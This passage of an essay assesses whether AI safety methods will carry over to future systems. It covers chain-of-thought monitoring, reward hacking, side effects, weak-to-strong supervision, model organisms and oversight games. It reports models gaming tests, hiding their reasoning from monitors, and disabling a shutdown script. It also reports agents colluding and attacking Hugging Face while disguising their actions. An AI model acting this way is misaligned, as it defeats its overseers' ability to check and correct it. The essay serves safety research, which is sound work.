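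Chain-of-thought monitoring also offered some help with overseeing models more capable than their overseers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its chain of thought.

Few people had planned for AI systems to reason in text that humans can read. In a talk published in November 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. A change in how people build AI can therefore also make safety easier. The story of the horses, when applied to AI, leaves out this possibility, and so do the optimists.

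Korbak and colleagues listed four ways in which the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning could disappear. More reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers might train the reasoning to look acceptable, so that it no longer reflected how the model reached its decisions. Training on the final answers might indirectly have a similar effect. New designs might let a model do its long reasoning without writing it down. They added that more capable models might learn to hide their reasoning on purpose.

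By the end of 2025 researchers had proposed ways to measure such a decline, including those in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote, was less likely to include incriminating information, and evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests.

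These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found Astra better aligned in other respects. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good news, but it is less reassuring if some of the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning.

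Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do more without writing anything down, so fewer tasks force them to reveal their thinking.

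Other people worry more about Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that part of the network runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the output back in without turning it into text. This saves computation but leaves some of the reasoning unwritten. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki said the difficulties ahead didn't depend on such changes. Several critics worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra itself.

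OpenAI has an interest in playing down the role of its own design choice, and outsiders can't yet settle the question. But the answer makes little difference to whether the method will carry over to later systems. If Pachocki is right, the method weakened because models of the same general kind became more capable. If the critics are right, a modest design change can weaken it, and that change fits easily within DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm.

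The method is still useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki hopes to strengthen the method, partly by combining it with monitors of the network's internal activity. But The Stack reported that Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that it "has no good substitute now".

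### Carry-over as a product

For a method to help with a later system, the problem has to persist, the method still has to apply, and it has to be strong enough. We can therefore write its chance of carrying over as a product:

carry-over = P(problem persists) × P(method still applies, if the problem persists) × P(method is strong enough, if it applies)

Suppose someone gives these factors the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.2, although no single factor is below 0.5. The numbers are only illustrative, but estimating each factor separately shows where people disagree. Manure removal failed because the problem disappeared. The problem that written reasoning helps with clearly persists, since developers still need to know what their models are trying to do. The doubts are about how much of their reasoning future models will write down and how reliably monitors can catch a model that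 tries to hide something.

The "if" in the second and third factors is important. People often estimate each factor separately and then multiply, which gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. They may not be, because a change of paradigm could remove both the problem and the method. Suppose the current paradigm has an even chance of lasting, and that the problem and the method are independent once we know whether it has lasted:

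| | Problem persists | Method still applies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm lasts | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Paradigm changes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The true chance of both is 0.48, higher than the 0.4 found by multiplying the two averages. With a strength factor of 0.5, using the true chance raises carry-over from 0.2 to 0.24.

Dependence can also lower the result. If systems become vastly more capable than their overseers, the problem is most likely to persist and the method is least likely to be strong enough. Suppose systems have an even chance of exceeding their overseers moderately or vastly. In the moderate case, the problem persists with probability 0.6 and the method is strong enough with probability 0.9. In the vast case, those probabilities are 1.0 and 0.1. The averages are again 0.8 and 0.5. If the method still applies half the time in both cases,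 carry-over falls to 0.16.

The same issue affects a funder who supports several methods. If five methods each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working on later systems, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent. If all five depend on models writing their reasoning in readable English, they could fail together, and that chance could be as low as 20 per cent.

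## What became of earlier safety work aimed at future systems?

Much of the safety research from about 2014 to 2020 was aimed at systems that didn't exist yet. The systems of 2025 and 2026 are close enough to what researchers imagined that we can start to judge how useful that work was. It could have been useful by foreseeing a problem that did appear or by supplying a solution that developers can use, and foreseeing a problem is much easier than solving it.

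The table gives rough scores for six bets. Researchers get credit for foresight if they described how a problem would arise before it caused serious trouble. They get credit for a solution if developers use it on current systems and it reduces the problem.

| Bet | Did researchers foresee the problem? | Did they supply a usable solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, in some detail | Partly: developers can often catch it but can't prevent it |
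| Side effects | Yes, but they expected a different cause | Hardly |
| Learning from human preferences | Yes | Yes, for work that people can judge |
| Gridworld tests | Mostly | They supplied tests, which are still in use |
| Agent foundations | Partly | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes, though the attacks have changed | Hardly |

### Reward hacking

In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents was mostly about superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought this led to needless speculation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems that people could already study in ordinary machine learning. They expected such work to help with "both short- and long-term" risks.

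One of the five problems described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper argued that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, because a complex system is more likely to contain a loophole, just as a complex program is more likely to contain a bug. A capable agent could also tamper with the sensor or computer that calculates its reward. In the simple systems of 2016, according to the paper, these problems might not occur, or developers might correct them without much harm.

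Ten years later, reward hacking is common enough to interfere with measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model used its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusts none of these figures, and warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but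 this gives little reason to doubt the finding because it reflects badly on OpenAI's model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger case. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Amodei and colleagues had described this behavior, including the attempts to tamper with the scoring, except that these agents were after a test score rather than a training reward.

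The remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggested have done less well. They listed ten and called them all preliminary. These included capping the reward, combining several rewards that would be hard to fool at once, and isolating the agent from its reward signal. Another was to lay "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would alert the developers if an agent exploited them, though they warned that a capable agent might see through one. Developers do now isolate and monitor their agents. But the isolation failed in July, and agents disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

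In its June report, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed so much misbehaviour, and partly credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look good. Korbak recalled that hardly anyone had expected such reasoning to be readable, so the safety plans of 2016 contributed little to one of the most useful defences against reward hacking in 2026.

### Side effects

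Suppose a robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. It will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in its objective mentions vases. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but not for every other thing that people would mind losing. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. The simplest version subtracts something from the reward *R* according to how far the current state *s*ₜ is from the starting state *s*₀:

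adjusted reward = *R* − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

Here *d* measures the distance between the two states and λ sets the size of the penalty. They saw immediately that this wouldn't work, because the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't harmless for a robot holding something heavy. They also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. But the standard measure counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single bit of influence, and a robot might smash the vase now to remove its ability to smash it later.

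Researchers went on to develop better penalties. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks (2020)*, for instance, explores rewarding an agent for leaving other tasks possible. Most of this work used small simulated worlds, and there is little sign that developers use it to train language models.

One reason may be that the problem has changed. The robot imagined in 2016 could not know that anyone cared about the vase. A language model has read a great deal about what people care about, and METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A better description of harm wouldn't have been enough to stop them. Amodei and colleagues were right that agents would do damage in pursuit of a narrow goal, but agents now seem to lack the motivation to avoid that damage more than the information they would need to avoid it.

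### Learning from human preferences

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and proposed to learn the reward from people's judgements. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning rewards to what happens in the clips, and the agent trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. People keep comparing new clips as the agent changes. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, then

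P(person prefers clip 1) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.

With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned almost as well as robots that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons to teach a robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, in less than an hour. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved at most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the long run, the researchers wanted powerful systems to serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

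Developers later used the same procedure on language models, a very different kind of system from the one its inventors tested, with two written answers in place of the two clips. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and the method became standard. It may also have sped up AI development, but it has the clearest present payoff of the six bets.

Its main weakness, that the predicted reward may capture only part of what people want, was also visible in 2017. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* describes the same failure in language models, which often produced text that the learned reward rated very highly but human raters disliked. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking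 in Language Model Agents*, give a later example, the tendency of some OpenAI chat models to flatter their users.

Many recent models also train on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. Çağatan and Zhao note that these models have found subtler ways to cheat. Human feedback was meant for tasks without a well-defined reward, so it was unlikely to remove loopholes from rewards that people still specify themselves.

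### Eight problems on a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues turned eight safety problems into puzzles on grids of at most ten by ten squares. They chose the problems with very powerful future agents in mind. They thought the puzzles could serve as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that misbehaves on a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in critical real-world uses, where testing is far harder.

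In each puzzle the agent receives a visible reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they actually want. In the side-effects puzzle, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals (2026)*, which reuses five of the puzzles, reports a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for an agent that pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. An agent that takes a slightly longer route earns 43 on both. So an agent that responds only to the visible reward will push the box into the corner to gain two points.

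Leike and colleagues called a puzzle a specification problem if the two scores differed. If the scores were the same but something else, such as a changed layout, made the task difficult, they called it a robustness problem. They argued that agents have an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. If so, specification problems should persist as agents improve, which is one of the more testable forecasts from this period.

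In 2017, Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, which did badly on most puzzles of both kinds. Çağatan and Zhao gave text versions of the puzzles to four language models without telling them the goal, the rewards or the safety rule. The table shows the average results for two of these models. The maximum scores are estimates, so a model can slightly exceed them.

| Puzzle | Kind | GPT-5-mini: visible / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: visible / hidden | Highest hidden score |
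|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Specification | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | about 40 |
| Boat race | Specification | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 | about 45 |
| Tomato watering | Specification | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | about 15 |
| Off switch | Specification | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 | about 40 |
| Island | Robustness | 46.0 | 45.5 | about 45 |
| Whisky and gold | Robustness | 47.9 | 44.2 | about 45 |
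| Friend or foe | Robustness | 32.5 | 38.4 | about 40 |
| Lava | Robustness | −34.1 | −6.5 | about 40 |

The forecast holds up fairly well. Both models did well on three of the four robustness problems and had much more trouble with specification. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini shuttled between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. Both models failed the lava puzzle, but smaller models improved steadily on it when Çağatan and Zhao trained them on the visible reward. In the boat race, the same training left the two largest of these smaller models with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

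Robustness problems didn't always correct themselves. In the island puzzle, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, because they lost fewer points by ending quickly than by wandering. Some of the untrained models' failures may simply have been confusion about the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which was still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score without that instruction.

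The puzzles are hard to interpret as safety checks. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent score on the off-switch puzzle, which tests whether an agent accepts interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to pick up. Leike and colleagues had warned that a test can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. Failures are also hard to interpret, since companies sell models that fail some of these puzzles and people use them for plenty of ordinary work. But the original claim was about safety-critical uses, where failing a puzzle is more worrying.

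The researchers also left out problems involving several agents because these were difficult to specify on a grid. Nine years later, hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's theoretical work is the hardest to evaluate, partly because its supporters promised few results that anyone could check. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called for agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Pachocki now describes nearly the same thing as the fundamental challenge of alignment, so the theorists deserve some credit for foresight. People at MIRI also influenced experiments by helping to develop the gridworld that tests whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. In June 2026, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which METR was evaluating it.

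MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, a 2016 procedure that assigns increasingly sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It needs far too much computation to be practical, and no major developer is known to use it, or anything else from the agenda, to make a present system safer.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes work on highly reliable agent designs as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches in the field. Its supporters have made at least two cases for it. The modest case is that clearer concepts would help developers predict and fix safety problems, even if nobody wrote down exact equations. The ambitious case is that a precise theory would let people build an agent they fully understood.

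In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, evaluated MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. His organisation had already expressed strong reservations about it. Dewey doubted that the theory would help people who build real systems, and saw more promise in systems that learn from humans how to reason. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his evaluation, one reader quoted Krakovna's argument for supporting MIRI anyway. She thought that the field should cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI, and that MIRI was exploring a combination of assumptions that nobody else was.

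So far, Dewey's doubts look justified. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But this was a judgement about the time available, and it doesn't show that the theory was mistaken or that it would be useless even after another thirty years of work. It also doesn't refute Krakovna, since anyone who spreads research across different assumptions should expect some of it to fail.

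### Adversarial robustness

Since about 2013, researchers have known that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)* called the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large" because an attacker could often reduce even a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Amodei and colleagues proposed using defences against these attacks to protect learned rewards from reward hacking.

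For image classifiers, researchers can state the problem exactly. A classifier *f* is robust on an image *x* if

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε

where ε is a small limit that the researchers choose. Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems like this one, and that careless evaluation has often held it back.

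They think the move to language models has made things worse. A language model has no single well-defined task, so it has nothing quite like the correct label that a classifier should keep. An attacker can write almost anything, from a polite lie about being a doctor to pages of nonsense. Researchers then have to decide whether the model's answer was harmful, which may depend on who asked and why. They mainly argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title. Without a proper way to measure progress, nobody can be sure there has been none.

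Still, this is little progress for more than a decade of work, and it complicates the case for experiments over theory. Progress was limited even though researchers on adversarial robustness had the advantages that Hendrycks and Mazeika value in experimental research, including real systems to attack, quick feedback and, at least for images, an exact definition of success.

### How far to trust the scores

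All six bets are well known, most of them because they relate to what happened later. A fair test would randomly sample safety projects from the same years, including those nobody cites any more. That would probably lower the score for foresight, and perhaps for solutions.

Vague forecasts are also easy to count as correct afterwards. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common but gave no date or rate, so almost any increase would have seemed to prove them right. The forecast about specification and robustness problems was riskier, because language models could have done equally well on both. None of these researchers gave probabilities for their predictions, so we can't tell how much of their success was luck.

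The projects weren't independent either, because some of the same people worked on them. Christiano and Amodei worked on both the 2016 list of problems and the paper on human preferences. Leike, Martic and Shane Legg worked on both the preferences paper and the gridworlds. The better results may therefore reflect the good judgement of a few people more than the merits of a general approach.

The scores could also change, because the systems of 2026 are still not the ones most of these researchers were ultimately worried about. Some of MIRI's work may become useful if later systems come closer to the ideal agents in its theory. And human feedback has done well partly because people can still judge much of what a language model produces.

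## How can a method be tested before the system it is meant for exists?

It took about ten years to find out how the safety bets of 2016 turned out. People choosing between projects today need evidence sooner, and for systems that don't exist yet, that evidence has to come from stand-ins. Researchers mainly use four kinds of indirect test, all of which help estimate whether a method will still apply later and whether it will be strong enough, two of the factors in the carry-over product.

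| Test | What goes in | What researchers measure | Where the inference can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down problem | A weak model supervising a stronger one | How well the stronger model does despite poor supervision | People may make different errors from a weak model |
| Deliberately flawed model | A model that researchers train to misbehave | How far the misbehaviour spreads, or whether a method detects it | The flaw may look different when nobody planted it |
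| Trend | Results from models of different abilities, or from different kinds of training | How the results vary | The pattern may not continue |
| Proxy task | A task that researchers can measure today | Success at the task | Success may stop tracking the larger goal |

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied on a small scale how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they put a weak model in the human's place. The weak model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making plenty of mistakes. A much stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The researchers also train a copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They then calculate how much of the gap the student has recovered:

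gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with perfect supervision − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student 75 and the perfectly supervised copy 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Training rewards the student for copying its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped that the strong student model already had the ability to do the task and that the labels only had to bring it out. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably has some ability to detect whether the code does what the user asked.

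Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to training from human feedback, and they concluded that such training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

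"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives two reasons why its test may be too easy. First, a future model will know a great deal about people, so it may easily predict what a human supervisor would wrongly approve. GPT-4 had less reason to know a small model's typical mistakes, so it was less likely to copy them. Second, GPT-4 had read many examples of people doing these tasks well. Nobody can supply such examples of superhuman work, so superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out.

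*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors. The main constraints are the supervisor's accuracy, how well its confidence matches that accuracy, and the training objective. If the student trains on the supervisor's labels for too long, it starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

Later experiments scored much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models and asked the student to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. A team of AI agents then found a method that recovered 97 per cent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that this method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics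 and 47 per cent in coding.

But the progress didn't carry over to a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78 per cent of the gap on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgement, and they suspect it didn't work well enough. They also think that the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

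Some of the agents' other methods avoided the problem. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the result. They were able to catch the shortcut because both it and the answers were easy to understand, which won't be true of work that no human can check.

Anthropic later had agents work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agents closed 65 per cent of what the company calls the model's safety gap, against 72 per cent for the version it released. The problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developing a method on the model that will use it helps, which is impossible before that model exists.

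### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also create the failure they fear and study it. They call the resulting models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. For GPT-4o, they used about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code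 for a class on computer security. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

This matters for future systems because developers can reward bad behaviour by accident. If a small amount of narrow misbehaviour always spread this way, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests might become generally hostile.

Bad behavior trained into a model doesn't always spread to the rest of what it does. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes invented new ways to cheat in unfamiliar settings, but hardly changed otherwise. Betley and colleagues got their insecure-code result by training models to imitate written examples. That result may be a poor guide for a developer whose model picks up cheating during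 reinforcement learning, because the developer's situation is closer to the reinforcement learning experiment. How researchers plant a failure can affect what they find.

The overall rate of bad answers can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. It compared each flawed model with one trained on harmless data, and checked whether the flawed model had simply become less capable or less coherent. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. A detection method that works on one model could therefore miss the problem in another with a similar overall rate.

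Researchers can also use flawed models to practise detection. Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The researchers had access to the training data, and a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so searching the data well could help greatly. There might be no such documents if a future model developed a goal that nobody intended. Passing this exercise therefore shows only that a method can find a deliberately planted goal, though a method that fails is unlikely to succeed later.

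### Trends in oversight and values

Instead of relying on one pair of models, researchers can test many and look for a pattern. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker. They gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer (*O*) and one as attacker (*A*), using the Elo system from chess:

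P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected game ratings to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played as well as anyone could. They found all three stages in a simple counting game.

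They used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a stronger one still. If every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps with an 80 per cent chance each give a 51 per cent chance overall. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail, so the best number of steps depends on the game. If attackers have the advantage at equal general ability, one step is usually best.

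The table shows the estimated success for the best number of steps when the final attacker's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
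| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so its large lead over the other methods may overstate how well it works. Overseers do worst in Wargames because they start so far behind the attackers, even though they gain more from greater ability. In most games, the overseers' estimated success rate falls further as the ability gap grows.

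These numbers are discouraging for anyone who plans to supervise superintelligence with a chain of weaker models, but they are rough. The attackers were prompted to misbehave, and pretending to escape in a story is quite different from escaping. The hidden faults in the code were often obvious to people. In the debates, the two sides always opposed each other, whereas capable models might cooperate to fool the judge.

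The coding game also shows that a trend can depend on something temporary. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Once a program worked, a stronger model was no better at getting it past the overseer. The attackers' advantage might therefore stop growing once nearly all their programs work, but the calculation assumes that the trend lines continue without levelling off. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could eventually give an estimate of the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The present games are more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating percentages.

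Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for patterns in how training a model on one value changes its others. Developers want their models to follow dozens of values at once and can't test every combination. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can have the side effect of making them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

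Researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using two training methods. Then they put each model in situations where two values conflicted and recorded which it followed. If a model followed honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant cases before training on another value and 80 per cent afterwards, it had closed half the gap to 100 per cent and scored 0.5. If it followed honesty less often than before, the score was negative.

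To predict these scores, the researchers recorded a network's internal activity for answers that followed a value and answers that went against it. The more similar this activity was for two values, the more training on one tended to strengthen the other. The rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.89 was the best this kind of method could achieve. Comparing the written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. So training on one principle may have little effect on another that sounds similar, which could be a problem for companies that design a model's character mainly by discussing a document.

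A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also concerns different values within the same models, so it is little evidence of whether a pattern will hold for the next generation. The values were related in similar ways in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84, which is somewhat encouraging, but the models were small and from the same period. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a related result, that a model's internal activity before training on a narrow task could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Both methods need a model that has finished the first part of its training. They can warn a developer a few weeks ahead, which is valuable, but they are less useful to a funder choosing research for systems ten years away.

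### Proxy tasks and the dispute over interpretability

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained why his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks in near-complete detail to working on problems with measurable results.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into a small number of patterns that researchers hope to recognise as concepts. It judged its progress by how accurately these patterns could reproduce the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate the reproduction had to be for the tool to be useful, and Nanda thinks he learned little in the first six months.

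He learned more once the team tried to use the tool. The researchers had expected detectors based on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tool was useful for forming hypotheses about what might be happening inside a model when researchers didn't know what to look for, but simpler methods worked better for detecting or changing a concept they already had in mind.

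Nanda's favourite example of a simpler method comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model never misbehaved, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model worked, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The method didn't require understanding the whole network, and sparse autoencoders gave no better results.

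DeepMind's team now pairs a larger goal that would help with very powerful AI, which it calls a North Star, with a proxy task that it can measure on present models. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from believing they are in a test, and the proxy task might be to do this with a current model. The researchers ask whether success at the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task. They still allow open-ended exploration, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has produced anything they can confirm. A correct prediction about how a model will behave can be enough.

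The approach doesn't require looking inside the model, either. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model, which had seemed to be resisting its operators, was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

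One reason for the change is that models have improved, so they are better proxies for future systems than the models of a few years ago. Researchers had speculated for years about models that recognise tests, but they had hardly any clear examples to study before 2025. The team also thinks that full reverse-engineering remains far off and that very powerful AI could arrive fairly soon, though it doesn't rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with enough time.

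Critics worry that a proxy will stop tracking the goal it stands in for. Suppose a lie detector works only when the decision to lie is explicit in the model's internal reasoning. It could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and miss every model that lies more subtly. DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep looking for such weaknesses in their own tasks, but a serious gap remains because nobody has a reliable way to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking a goal that can't be observed. The older research had a worse version of this problem, because its measure of accuracy was also a proxy and nobody had said what it was a proxy for.

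Others object that researchers can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics and evolution, let alone promised results within ten years. If researchers drop every idea that hasn't helped with a measurable task after a few weeks, they may drop the ones that would have explained how these systems work. A technique might also teach researchers a lot about a model but do worse than a well-written prompt on the chosen task, so a team that only looks at the score would abandon it.

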